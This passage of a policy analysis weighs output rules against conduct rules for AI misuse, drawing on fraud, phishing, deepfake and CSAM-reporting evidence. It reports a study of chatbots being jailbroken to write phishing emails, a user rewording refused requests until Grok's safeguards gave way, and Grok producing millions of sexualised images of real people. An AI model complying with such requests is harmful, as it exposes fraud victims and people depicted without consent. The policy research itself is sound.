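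The figures are also the company's own, and they conflict with others it has given. Fernández (2026), a government affairs executive at xAI, wrote to Senator Charles Grassley on 22 April that the company had submitted over 127,000 reports that year. The total in the July complaint was much lower. Part of the difference may be resubmissions, since xAI had sent fuller reports on 28,255 users by 10 January. The April total would mean one arrest for every 520 reports. Such problems are common. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024) found that only about half of firms released meaningful and reasonably accurate data on their reports.

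### Reports the police can't use

A report is of little use to the police if it doesn't help them find anyone. NCMEC named xAI as one of twelve companies for which more than half of 2025 reports lacked enough information to show where the offence took place. It also noted significant improvements by xAI in early 2026. Fernández says every report that year contained fuller data and that xAI had added internet addresses to help locate users. The Wyoming lawsuit alleges that the February tip contained neither the images nor the man's internet address, which officials had requested several times.

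Other companies report too much. In 2025 NCMEC received 1.5 million reports connected with generative AI, more than 1.1 million of them from Amazon's AI division. Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that Amazon had been scanning its training data for known abuse images. Amazon said that none of the 380,000 reports it sent in the first half of the year concerned AI-generated material. The company had deliberately set its scanner to flag too much, which produced many false positives, and NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that the reports didn't include the files. The Washington Times (2026) reports a similar complaint that the chat service Discord flagged images of adults and animal abuse as child exploitation and often left out users' locations.

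A company can be fined for knowingly failing to report abuse, but a useless report costs it almost nothing. It therefore has a reason to report too much, just as a provider facing large penalties for outputs has a reason to refuse too much. The burden of excessive reporting falls on NCMEC and the police. In 2025 NCMEC identified the American state involved in 1.9 million reports, an average of about 31,000 for each of the country's 61 regional task forces on internet crimes against children. NCMEC marked some 53,000 reports as urgent, which helps police decide what to investigate first, but an ordinary report may wait a long time.

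Prosecutors sometimes also have to prove whether an image is synthetic. American law treats genuine pictures of abused children more severely than pictures of children who don't exist, so a defendant may claim that a model made the picture. The TAKE IT DOWN Act has separate offences for genuine intimate images and for deepfakes, and a prosecutor has to know which to charge. Matthew Faranda-Diedrich, a lawyer who handles deepfake cases, told NPR that people often expect fakes to be as easy to spot as crude Photoshop edits were, but that the new ones look real.

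Detection software can misjudge whether a nude image is fake, so the original clothed photograph or the prompt on the suspect's phone is much better evidence. Prosecutors in fraud cases mostly don't need to prove that AI was used, because fraud law applies either way.

### Bans, threat reports and lawsuits

A provider can ban a user without waiting for the police, an extradition request or proof beyond reasonable doubt, and it pays for its own investigation. A ban may also be the only sanction available. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a hacking operation, apparently linked to Russian state espionage, that used Claude against more than 20 organisations, including Ukrainian and other European government bodies. An American court will probably never try the people behind it.

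However, banning the right person can be difficult. In another case in the same report, criminals stole a company's access key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, so the account belonged to one of their victims.

Such investigations are also labour-intensive. Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing those with enough detail for a thorough assessment. xAI suspended more than 60 times as many accounts in about half a year, so it can't have investigated most of them as closely.

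OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) shows how much providers depend on one another to find misuse. After a lead from WhatsApp, OpenAI banned a network of accounts, very probably in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to run romance, investment and gambling scams and to impersonate police. The network may have been in contact with hundreds of targets. OpenAI also found signs that some of the people typing the messages had been trafficked. The threat of prison is unlikely to deter people whose captors force them to run scams.

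These reports are better evidence of how people misuse models than of whether bans reduce harm. Anthropic says it selected notable cases, not typical ones, and OpenAI doesn't know how much the Cambodian network stole or whether its members carried on with another model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says such groups may use different models at different stages of their work, so losing one account may only slow them down.

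A provider can also sue a user. Reuters' *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'* (2026) describes xAI's case against Harwood as one of the first that an AI company has brought against a user for allegedly generating explicit material. xAI says Grok refused his requests and he kept rewording them until he got around its safeguards. The company wants damages and a permanent ban, according to The Next Web's *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. But the police had arrested Harwood five months before the lawsuit, so it didn't help catch him, and it adds little to the threat of a long prison sentence. The lawsuit may be more useful to xAI in cases where it is the defendant, as support for its argument that users are to blame for what Grok generates.

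### When a provider should call the police

In June 2025, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged a ChatGPT account for content about gun violence. Staff reviewed and banned the account but did not tell the police. Eight months later, its owner, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school.

OpenAI's policy was to contact the police only about "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". According to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a critical account by the law firm Edelson, about a dozen employees had looked at the activity and some wanted to alert the police. The company later said that too many referrals could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced.

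In a letter to the Canadian government, O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, wrote that staff had seen no credible and imminent planning at the time. She said that OpenAI no longer required a user to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before it made a referral, and that it would now refer the same account. The ban had not alerted anyone, and it did not keep Van Rootselaar off ChatGPT. O'Leary disclosed that Van Rootselaar had used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police released the name.

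British Columbia sued OpenAI on 21 September 2026, relying on California law. Sharma (2026) points out in *B.C. sues OpenAI* that no court has applied a duty to warn the police to an AI company. The best-known California precedent, from 1976, requires therapists to take reasonable care to protect people whom their patients seriously threaten. A therapist has met the patient and may know who is in danger, whereas OpenAI had only a stranger's messages. But OpenAI had read them and judged them serious enough for a ban, so its position is harder to defend than if it had known nothing. The province would also have to show that a warning would probably have prevented the attack.

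A lower threshold for reporting users would find more dangerous people but also send the police to more harmless ones. Suppose a provider has 500 million users, of whom 500 are planning serious violence. It correctly reports 400 of them and wrongly reports one in every 100,000 of the other users. The police receive about 5,400 names, and about 5,000 of those people had no violent plans. They might include novelists, frightened teenagers and people who were briefly angry. OpenAI reports far fewer people. It made over 200 referrals between July and September 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), but it gave no breakdown, so the figure doesn't show how many were false alarms.

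The South Korean lawyer Jung Ho-seon (2026) writes in a column for the news site iNews24 that a provider may face a negligence claim if it stays silent and be accused of breaching privacy law if it hands over a conversation. A provider that looks for dangerous users may also end up with more liability than one that never looks. If courts punish silence but not mistaken reports, providers will probably report too much, as Amazon did. A legislature could reduce both problems by defining what counts as a serious threat and protecting companies that report one in good faith, but it would still have to give them a reason to look for dangerous users.

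### The surveillance objection

Privacy advocates can object that conduct rules let people generate what they like only because someone watches what they do with it. To find misusers, a provider has to read conversations, or at least scan them with software, and keep records that link outputs to accounts. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and politics, and some may stop if they think the police could see their conversations. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* presents the case as a conflict between public safety and privacy from both companies and governments.

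Filtering can be more private than finding and punishing users. Software can block a request for a nude picture of a colleague without recording who asked, whereas a prosecutor needs the name. In practice, providers often block such requests and also record who made them.

A conduct rule requires more surveillance when it applies before a crime than when it applies afterward. Police investigating a completed fraud can start with the victim, the phone records and the bank transfer. James Strahler, who was convicted under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, came to the authorities' attention because a victim reported threatening messages, and the evidence of his AI use was on his phone. When someone is still planning a crime, there is no victim to report it, so the authorities depend on someone monitoring the conversations. The privacy objection is therefore much stronger against early intervention, as in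 Tumbler Ridge, than against ordinary fraud prosecutions.

Traceable outputs are a possible compromise. A provider could use logs or watermarks to link each voice clip to an account, and disclose the account only under a court order, without anyone reading the user's other conversations. The police would also know which company to ask. But the provider would have to keep a record of every lawful user, including satirists who want to stay anonymous, and a government that controlled its courts could use the system to find its critics. If a government required companies to scan private conversations, defendants in the United States could also argue that the company had acted as the government's agent and searched them without a warrant.

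Neither monitoring nor traceable outputs would work well for open-weight models, because the developer cannot see how they are used and users may be able to remove a watermark. Police would then have to rely on victims' reports and whatever they find on a suspect's devices.

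## Evidence from fraud

Victims' reports are also the main source of figures on how much fraud involves AI. In 2025 the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) began counting complaints that mention AI. Of the 1,008,597 complaints in its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), 22,364 (2.2%) mentioned AI. These accounted for $893 million (4.3%) of the $20.877 billion in losses.

### What the FBI counted

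The FBI labels a complaint as AI-related if it contains any reference to AI. Its count probably misses many cases because victims often can't tell that a scammer used AI. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia, many of them trafficking victims forced to work there. All 34 insiders they asked about AI reported using ChatGPT daily, mostly to translate messages, polish them and draft replies. A victim who receives a fluent message has no particular reason to mention AI in a complaint.

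Fake cryptocurrency investments, a speciality of these compounds, cost victims $7.2 billion in 2025. If a quarter of that money went to gangs that used chatbots, those gangs took $1.8 billion, twice the FBI's total for losses in all AI-related complaints.

The $893 million figure therefore probably understates fraud that involved AI, but it doesn't measure how much money AI caused people to lose. Gangs ran the same scams before chatbots existed, and some victims would have lost the same money to a message that a person wrote. Other complaints may mention AI only because the bait was a fake AI trading program.

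The average reported loss in AI-related complaints was about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. Most of that gap is due to the type of fraud. Investment scams account for $632 million of the $893 million in AI-related losses, and these scams cause large losses with or without AI. The average loss was about $145,000 in investment complaints that mention AI and $118,500 in all investment complaints. Calls from a supposed relative in distress, like the one to the grandmother, cost victims just over $5 million, or 0.6% of AI-related losses.

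### Messages that look innocent

An output rule against fraud requires providers to recognise fraudulent messages, but many of these could just as easily appear in a lawful conversation. In a romance-baiting scam, a stranger befriends someone online for weeks and then recommends a fake investment. Gressel and colleagues studied an operation of about 300 people in Myanmar, where 87% of the staff only contacted targets and built trust, asking about their jobs, families and hobbies. Senior staff took over to ask for money. A provider whose model was used for the earlier messages might see only a request to translate "Did you sleep well?" into Spanish.

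Gressel and colleagues ran romance-baiting conversations through moderation filters from Meta, Google and OpenAI, and the filters flagged none of them. These filters mainly detect content such as hate speech and threats. A filter trained on scams might do better, but it would also block a good deal of ordinary flirting. A provider could learn more from the pattern of use, because few honest users carry on dozens of romantic conversations at once.

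In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) tested whether chatbots would write scams on request, putting 40 requests to each of six models. Some requests openly asked for phishing emails, which trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away information, while others disguised the purpose or didn't state one. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 complied least often. The other four models each complied with at least 70% of the requests in at least one category. All six models date from 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

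The test also shows how hard it is to define a failure. One request was for a message in which a grandchild in distress asks a grandparent to send money quickly. Writing a convincing one could count as a failure, but a screenwriter, a fraud-awareness class or a grandchild in real trouble might want the same text. Heiding and Lermen themselves point out that malicious and legitimate messages can be identical in form.

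### Phishing experiments

Experiments on people give a better idea of what AI adds to a scam. The table shows how many recipients clicked the link in two such experiments, Heiding, Schneier and colleagues' *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) and Heiding, Lermen and colleagues' *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (2026).

| Type of email | 2023 study | 2026 study |
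|---|---|---|
| Generic phishing email | 19–28% | 12% |
| Written by AI | 30–44% | 54% |
| Designed by human experts | 69–79% | 54% |
| Written by AI with expert methods or human help | 43–81% | 56% |

For the later study, the team recruited 101 people, mainly at universities, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. An AI tool searched the web for information about each person in the two AI groups and used it to write a personalized email. The models were from 2024.

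The AI emails matched the experts', but each group had only about 25 people, so a measured rate of 54% is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 73%. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of authorship from that of personalisation. The experts wrote one email for their whole group, while the AI wrote a different one for each person, as Heiding, Lermen and colleagues explained in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), an earlier account of the same experiment.

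AI's main advantage may therefore be its low cost. Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation makes large phishing campaigns up to 50 times more profitable. AI also helps defenders. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 97% of 363 phishing emails. It raised no false alarms on 18 legitimate emails, but that sample is so small that the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 15%.

Heiding and Lermen also sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers, and 12 people (11%) clicked. They don't report a comparison with human-written emails, so we can't tell from this result whether AI made a difference. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails, which may have made them more careful. Clicks also depended on the email, since four of the nine versions drew none, according to Carrier Management (2025).

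Some evidence suggests that AI can also make a scam more persuasive. Gressel and colleagues had 22 volunteers exchange messages with two partners for a week. The volunteers thought both were people, but one was an AI. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. Ten of them (about 46%) did so for the AI and four (18%) for the human. The human partners had six hours of training, so experienced scammers might have done better. The human partners also recommended a different app from the AI.

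*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) measured how suspicious people found AI-written and real phishing emails rather than how they acted on them, because testing the attacks on their actual targets would raise serious ethical concerns. For similar reasons, none of these experiments measured how much money people would lose.

### Proof of consent for cloned voices

Output rules suit voice cloning better than text, because the provider can check whether the speaker agreed rather than judge the message. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* examined six products and found that four lacked basic steps against unauthorised cloning. According to NBC Miami, users of four services only had to tick a box saying that the speaker had given permission. Descript required a recording of a specific consent statement, which is much harder to fake.

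Those findings date from March 2025, and some companies may have changed their checks since. In July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America (2026) asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general to investigate Speechify, which it said still relied on little more than a tick-box.

Requiring a recorded statement would be a minor nuisance for a patient who wants a copy of her own voice before surgery. It would also stop a satirist from imitating a politician, unless the rule made an exception. Scammers could still run an open-weight voice model, or pretend to be a grandson by sobbing over a bad phone line, as callers did long before voice cloning. The check is easy enough to be worthwhile anyway, but the FBI's $5 million figure suggests that it would prevent only a small part of reported AI fraud.

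### The fake Biden calls

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received calls that used an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice to discourage them from voting. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted arranging the calls. The case concerned an election rather than money, but it tested rules that also apply to fraudulent calls.

On 8 February the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI voices count as "artificial or prerecorded" under a 1991 telephone law. Callers who use them therefore need the recipient's prior consent, as the website AI Standard of Care explains. This is a conduct rule because it applies to placing the call, whether the message is true or false. A candidate who clones her own voice for campaign calls needs consent too.

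The FCC didn't need that ruling to punish Kramer. His calls displayed the phone number of a local political figure who was not involved. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) fined him $6 million under a 2009 law against falsifying caller ID. That law would have applied equally if he had hired a human impressionist. Other people cloned the voice and placed the calls, but the FCC treated Kramer as the caller because he had written the script, hired the person who made the recording and chosen the number, according to Perkins Coie, a law firm.

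State prosecutors were less successful. In June 2025 a jury acquitted Kramer of every charge of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, as Ramer reported in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (2025).

There appears to be no public record of Kramer paying the fine. Lingo Telecom, the phone company that transmitted the calls, agreed to pay $1 million, half of what the FCC had first sought, according to WBUR (2024). The Wall Street Journal found in 2019 that the FCC had fined individual robocallers $208 million since 2015 and collected $6,790.

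The ruling on AI voices seems to restrain callers who obey the law. In August 2026 the conservative group Club for Growth asked the FCC for permission to use AI voices without consent before the midterm elections. The FCC said it had "zero plans" to act on the request, according to Token Runner's *Robocalls Before the Midterms* (2026). Swindlers, however, are unlikely to ask for permission. The ruling is also legally vulnerable, because the Supreme Court decided in 2025 that federal trial courts don't have to accept the FCC's reading of the 1991 law.

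### The impersonation rule

The FTC has a broader conduct rule, which since April 2024 has banned people from posing as a business or government agency in commerce, whether or not they use AI. Such deception was already illegal, but the rule makes it easier for the FTC to obtain civil penalties and refunds. The agency brought five cases under it in the first year.

The rule does not cover a caller who poses as somebody's grandson. In 2024 the FTC proposed extending it to the impersonation of individuals, and to companies that supply tools or services they know, or have reason to know, will be used for impersonation. The FTC does not appear to have adopted either change.

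Reported losses from government impersonation have kept rising, from $394 million in 2023, the last full year before the rule, to $798 million in 2025, according to the FBI. Losses from all online crime rose more slowly over the same period, by 67%. Impersonation losses might have grown even more without the rule, but the figures show no sign that it deterred anyone.

One difficulty is that many of the callers work abroad. In 2025 the FBI and Indian police made about 175 arrests in joint operations against fraudulent call centres. Victims filed more than 80,000 complaints that year about government impersonation and fake technical support, the two frauds these centres specialise in. That is about one arrest for every 460 complaints, though a single arrest can end many frauds. For example, a raid in Noida led to six arrests over a scheme that had cheated more than 600 Americans.

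A new criminal law would probably change little. According to Biometric Update's *AI voice fraud draws new congressional scrutiny* (2026), the proposed AI Fraud Accountability Act would set a maximum sentence of three years in prison for digital impersonation with intent to defraud. Wire fraud already carries up to 20 years. The bill would expressly apply to offenders abroad, but American police would still need a foreign government to hand them over.

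### What spam and telemarketing laws achieved

Older laws against unwanted messages offer better evidence on deterrence, because researchers have had two decades to study them. The CAN-SPAM Act, in force since January 2004, requires commercial emails to identify their senders honestly and let recipients opt out. In *CAN SPAM Act* (2009), the criminologist Alex Kigerl analysed about 2 million spam emails from 1998 to 2008 and compared monthly trends before and after the act. He found no effect on the amount of spam, or on how much of it came from the United States. Of the three requirements he checked, compliance with one got worse and compliance with the other two didn't change.

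The National Do Not Call Registry, which opened in 2003, had more success at first. In a survey less than a year later, registrants reported that telemarketing calls had fallen from an average of 30 a month to 6. This evidence is weaker than Kigerl's because it relies on people's memories, but the reported drop is large.

The difference probably arose because many telemarketers were lawful companies with an office and assets that a regulator could seize, while spammers could hide. The registry is therefore a reasonable guide to how political campaigns will respond to the FCC's ruling, but CAN-SPAM is a better guide to how fraudsters will respond. Police may pursue the theft of someone's savings harder than a junk email, which would make fraud laws a stronger deterrent. But Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one in 2,000 romance-baiting scammers is ever caught.

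Spammers were more vulnerable to losing their banks. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Kirill Levchenko and colleagues bought drugs, fake watches and software advertised in spam, and found that three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the advertised goods they studied. Later research found that sellers had trouble replacing accounts that banks closed after brand owners complained. Fraudsters who take cryptocurrency are harder to cut off this way.

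### Telephone and payment controls

Digitally signing phone calls is a measure against fraud that restricts neither what a model generates nor what the offender does. Since June 2021, large American phone companies have had to sign calls so that the receiving company can check whether the caller has a right to the number displayed. Complaints to the FTC about unwanted calls fell by more than half between 2021 and 2024. But people may have complained less without receiving fewer calls. YouMail, a call-blocking company, estimates that Americans received about 50 billion robocalls in 2021 and 53 billion in 2024, including lawful ones such as appointment reminders. The signatures are also only as reliable as the companies that provide them. Lingo, for example, gave the fake Biden calls the highest rating.

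Banks can freeze stolen money even after the victim has been deceived, if they act before the thief moves it on. In 2025 an FBI team asked them to do this in 3,900 cases involving $1.16 billion, and they froze $679 million, or 58%. For victims aged 60 and over, they froze about half the money. The money in these cases was probably easier to freeze than most, because the team needs a quick report and a traceable payment. The cases made up 0.4% of complaints, and the frozen money equalled about 3% of all reported losses.

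Freezing an account can also protect the next victim. In March 2025 the team froze an account that had received over $1.3 million from an older person in Missouri who was buying a property. A month later, fraudsters tricked a city government in Oregon into sending more than $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank recognised the problem and alerted the city's bank, which recalled the payment.

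The FBI also warns people who are still sending money to fake cryptocurrency investments. It contacted 3,780 of them in 2025, and 78% did not know they were being cheated. It estimates that the warnings saved them $226 million, about $60,000 each. That estimate depends on how much more they would have lost without the warnings, which nobody can observe.

Delaying a suspicious payment gives the victim time to reconsider. An 85-year-old retired doctor who clicked in Heiding and Lermen's experiment said his bank had recently saved him from losing money in a real scam by declining the transaction. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. If a bank holds an honest customer's payment by mistake, the payment usually still goes through a few days late, whereas a user whose request an AI filter wrongly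 blocks gets nothing. Delays help less with cryptocurrency, and complaints involving it account for 74% of AI-related losses. A bank can hold a transfer to a cryptocurrency exchange, but it can't recall the coins once the victim has sent them on.

Britain also requires banks to refund most people who were tricked into making a domestic transfer, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, so the receiving bank has a reason to close scammers' accounts. In the first months of the scheme, victims got back nearly 90% of the money eligible for a refund. Losses to this kind of fraud fell by 2% in 2024, when the scheme applied for less than three months, and rose by 12% in the first half of 2025, according to the trade association UK Finance. The scheme has shifted losses from victims to banks, but these totals don't show that it has reduced fraud. In the United States, someone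 like the grandmother, who sent the money herself, generally has no such right to a refund.

### The missing measurements

Output rules depend on fraud falling when AI help becomes harder to get, but nobody appears to have measured how much it does. If AI-written emails are about as persuasive as an expert's, filters would work mainly by making scams more expensive. The effect could differ greatly between offenders. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked workers still cost less than full automation, so a large gang could go back to scripts and human translators. A lone offender who speaks no English would struggle much more without a chatbot.

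Researchers also lack a good test of the newer conduct rules. The FCC's ruling and the FTC's impersonation rule apply throughout the United States, so researchers cannot compare states with and without them. A repeated survey of victims in several countries could provide a comparison.

Consent checks for cloned voices would be easier to study, because companies can introduce them at different times. In April 2026 Senator Maggie Hassan asked four voice-cloning companies how many violators they had caught and whether banned users could return under new accounts. Their answers could show how strictly each company enforces its rules. To find out whether the checks reduce fraud, researchers would also have to trace scam calls to the tools used to make them and see whether the callers stopped or switched to another tool.

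## Evidence from sexual deepfakes and harassment

Fake nudes differ from fraud in two ways that favour output rules. A provider can check a picture before the user sees it, and a fake nude is usually recognisable as a nude, whereas a fraudulent message often looks like an innocent one. The injury can also come earlier than in fraud, since a woman may be frightened and humiliated to learn that someone has made a fake nude of her, even if the maker has never shared it, and a rule against publishing would come too late to prevent that.

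Software can recognise such pictures fairly well. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) examined about 50,000 public conversations on the social network X in which xAI's Grok had generated an image. An open-weight model, Qwen3.5, flagged 2,643 of them as cases in which a user had asked for and received a sexualised picture of a real person. A human reviewer agreed about 1,526, or 3% of all the conversations. A filter that blocked everything Qwen3.5 flagged would therefore have stopped 1,526 abusive requests and wrongly refused 1,117 harmless ones. Those 1,117 are 2.3% of all harmless requests, a far higher share than the best filters against weapons information block. But the filter would still have refused fewer than one harmless request for each abusive one, because abuse was so common.

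A filter that detected only nudity would have done worse, because only about 42% of the abusive conversations included an explicit request to remove clothing or expose more of the body. Many users asked instead for a sexualised costume, a transparent dress or a different pose. The reviewer also couldn't check whether the person in the picture had consented, and in 57 cases the user claimed to be that person.

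### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Congress chose to regulate publication. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online without consent, whether the image is genuine or fake. A fake counts only if a reasonable person couldn't tell it from a genuine picture. If it shows an adult, prosecutors must also prove three things:

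- The person had not voluntarily exposed what the picture shows in a public or commercial setting.
- The picture is not a matter of public concern.
- The defendant intended the publication to cause harm, or it did cause harm.

The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the picture shows a minor. The Act does not punish someone who makes a fake nude of an adult and keeps it private. It also doesn't cover a fake of someone in a bikini, because its definition of an intimate image requires nudity or sexual content. It therefore didn't cover many of the pictures Grok made in early 2026.

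Since 19 May 2026, platforms that host users' posts have also had to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted or a representative, and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The request needs a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image and a statement that the person believes in good faith that it was published without consent. The FTC enforces these requirements and can seek civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation.

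Critics such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, expect platforms to remove lawful pictures as well under the Take It Down Act. A platform risks a penalty if it ignores a valid request, but the Act protects it from liability if it removes a lawful picture in good faith. The Act sets no specific penalty for false requests and gives the person who posted the picture no right to contest its removal. A politician could use the Act to remove an unflattering but lawful photograph, and Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he planned to use the law himself. Small forums may not have the staff to investigate a complaint within the Act's two-day deadline, and an encrypted messaging service can't see the pictures its users send.

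The reply is that platforms often did nothing when the law left the decision to them. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2024 audit in which researchers posted AI-generated nudes on X and reported them. Within three weeks, X had removed none of the images reported as non-consensual nudity, but it quickly removed those reported for copyright infringement. American copyright law gives platforms a strong incentive to act on such notices, so the audit suggests that a legal duty works. It also partly supports the critics, since a platform that removes pictures so quickly may not be checking complaints carefully.

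On balance, the duty seems reasonable. It applies only after someone complains about a particular image, so it interferes with much less lawful expression than a filter on every request does. Congress could meet much of the criticism by penalising knowingly false removal requests and letting the person who posted the image appeal. But the duty does little for a victim who doesn't know the image exists, and the 48 hours begin only when she reports it. The FTC has opened a website for complaints about platforms that don't comply. No published figures yet appear to show how quickly platforms remove images or how often they remove lawful ones.

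### James Strahler and the New York cases

James Strahler, of Columbus, Ohio, was the first person convicted under the Take It Down Act. In *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material* (2026), the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio says he harassed at least six women between December 2024 and June 2025 with threats and with real and fake nude images. He sent one woman's co-workers a fabricated video of her. He also made sexual images of boys from his community and posted more than 700 images to a website dedicated to child sexual abuse. In April 2026 he pleaded guilty to cyberstalking, producing obscene images of children and publishing digital forgeries. A judge later sentenced him to 15 years in prison, according to 404 Media's *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*.

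Strahler had more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based AI models on his phone. If one provider had refused his requests, he could have tried another within minutes. This counts against relying on a single company's filter, but not against a rule that covers the whole market. The figures don't show how many of those tools he used or whether any refused him.

The case is also weak evidence that punishment works. A&E Crime + Investigation's *An Ohio Man Was the First to Be Convicted* reports that Strahler admitted sending the messages when local police first spoke to him, and that they charged him with several misdemeanours in January 2025. After his release he kept stalking his first victim. Police seized his phone in April and discovered that he had been targeting other women, but he remained free until June and did not stop when the TAKE IT DOWN Act was signed in May.

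A supporter of conduct rules could fairly blame weak enforcement. An Ohio detective said the state had no law against sexual extortion at the time, so the available charge was minor. Holding the offender in January might have spared some of the later victims. His 15-year sentence will protect people from him for a long time, but it is little evidence of whether the Act itself deters, because the Act's maximum of two or three years was only a small part of the sentence he faced.

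The two New York cases involve publication on a much larger scale. In *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography* (2026), the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York alleges that Cornelius Shannon posted at least 360 albums of deepfakes showing about 90 women, and that the albums drew millions of views. Arturo Hernandez allegedly posted about 113 albums showing some 50 women, including some who were not public figures. The FBI arrested both men in May 2026. They are presumed innocent and face up to two years in prison if convicted.

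All the albums in the complaints date from 19 May 2025 or later. Prosecutors could charge only what the men published after the Act took effect, so the dates are not evidence that the men knew about the law and ignored it. But if the allegations are true, for a year the threat of prosecution did not deter them and nobody stopped them.

### Grok before and after the restrictions

Grok provides a rare chance to see what happens when a company restricts a popular tool. X users could ask Grok to alter someone's photograph by replying to it, and Grok would post the result publicly. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report that interest surged on 31 December 2025, when Elon Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that and more than 4.4 million in the nine days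 after.

Two organisations estimated how many were sexualised. The table compares their methods.

| | The New York Times | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 31 December to 8 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| Images examined | 525,000, all from 1 to 7 January | Random sample of 20,000 |
| What counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of anyone, including people in underwear or swimwear |
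| Method | Two AI models, with manual checks of a selection | AI-assisted classification |
| Share sexualised | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | 3 million |

Neither figure is a count of victims. As Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out, the center did not look at the prompts, so its total includes pictures of imaginary people and perhaps of the users themselves. The center extrapolated its estimate of about 23,000 images of children from 101 in its sample. Given sampling error alone, the true number could be from about 19,000 to 28,000, and the classifier may also have misjudged some ages.

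Nobody seems to have classified the images from before the surge in the same way. But even if all 311,762 had been sexualised pictures of women, the number of such pictures would still have risen almost sixfold. A convenient tool and a burst of publicity were enough to cause this increase, without most users gaining any new skill.

X then restricted the feature in two steps. On 8 or 9 January, depending on the report, it limited image generation through Grok's account to paying users. On 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that the first step greatly reduced the number of images. After the second, Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

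Fontana and colleagues collected their conversations between 19 February and 27 March, after both steps. Their 3% can't be compared directly with the earlier 41% or 65%, because they counted only cases in which a user explicitly requested a sexualised picture of a real person and Grok complied. An invented woman in a bikini would count in the January figures but not in theirs. They also had no comparable sample from before the restrictions. Even so, the difference is so large that abuse on Grok's public account very probably fell a great deal.

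The remaining cases were concentrated among persistent users. Of the 839 people responsible for the 1,526 cases, nine accounted for a fifth of the total. If X had banned each person after their first abusive picture in the sample, it would have prevented 687 cases (45%), provided that nobody returned with a new account. Penalties for individual users could therefore have complemented the filter.

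It is unknown whether total abuse fell as much, because the restrictions on X did not extend to Grok's own app and website. Futurism (2026) notes that the web version still generated graphic sexual images for free. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* describes Telegram users sharing tips for getting convincing results. These reports show that alternatives existed, but not how many people moved to them, and outsiders cannot count images that users generate in private.

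Even if many users moved to Grok's app to make the pictures, restricting the public account still prevented some humiliation. A picture made in the app does not automatically appear under the victim's own post, where her friends and followers can see it.

### When a large site closes

MrDeepfakes, then one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, closed on 5 May 2025 after a service provider withdrew its support. The House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act a week earlier. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested whether activity moved to 4chan and two other forums, which they don't name.

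They used synthetic control. For each deepfake category, they found a weighted mix of the forum's other pornographic categories whose activity had closely matched that category's before the House vote. They then used the mix to predict the deepfake category's activity over the next 23 weeks if nothing had happened, and compared the prediction with the actual activity.

| Forum and category | What they counted | Average weekly difference from the prediction |
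|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 |
| Website A, deepfakes | Posts | +737 |
| Website A, deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Posts | +103 |
| Website B, fakes | Posts | +17 (could easily be chance) |
| Website B, celebrities | Posts | −65 (could be chance) |

The 4chan category is a good indicator of demand for sexual deepfakes, because 86% of a sample of 1,000 opening posts asked other users to make them. The 4chan result is less certain than the results for Website A, because there were few comparable categories and an outage had closed 4chan until three days before the vote.

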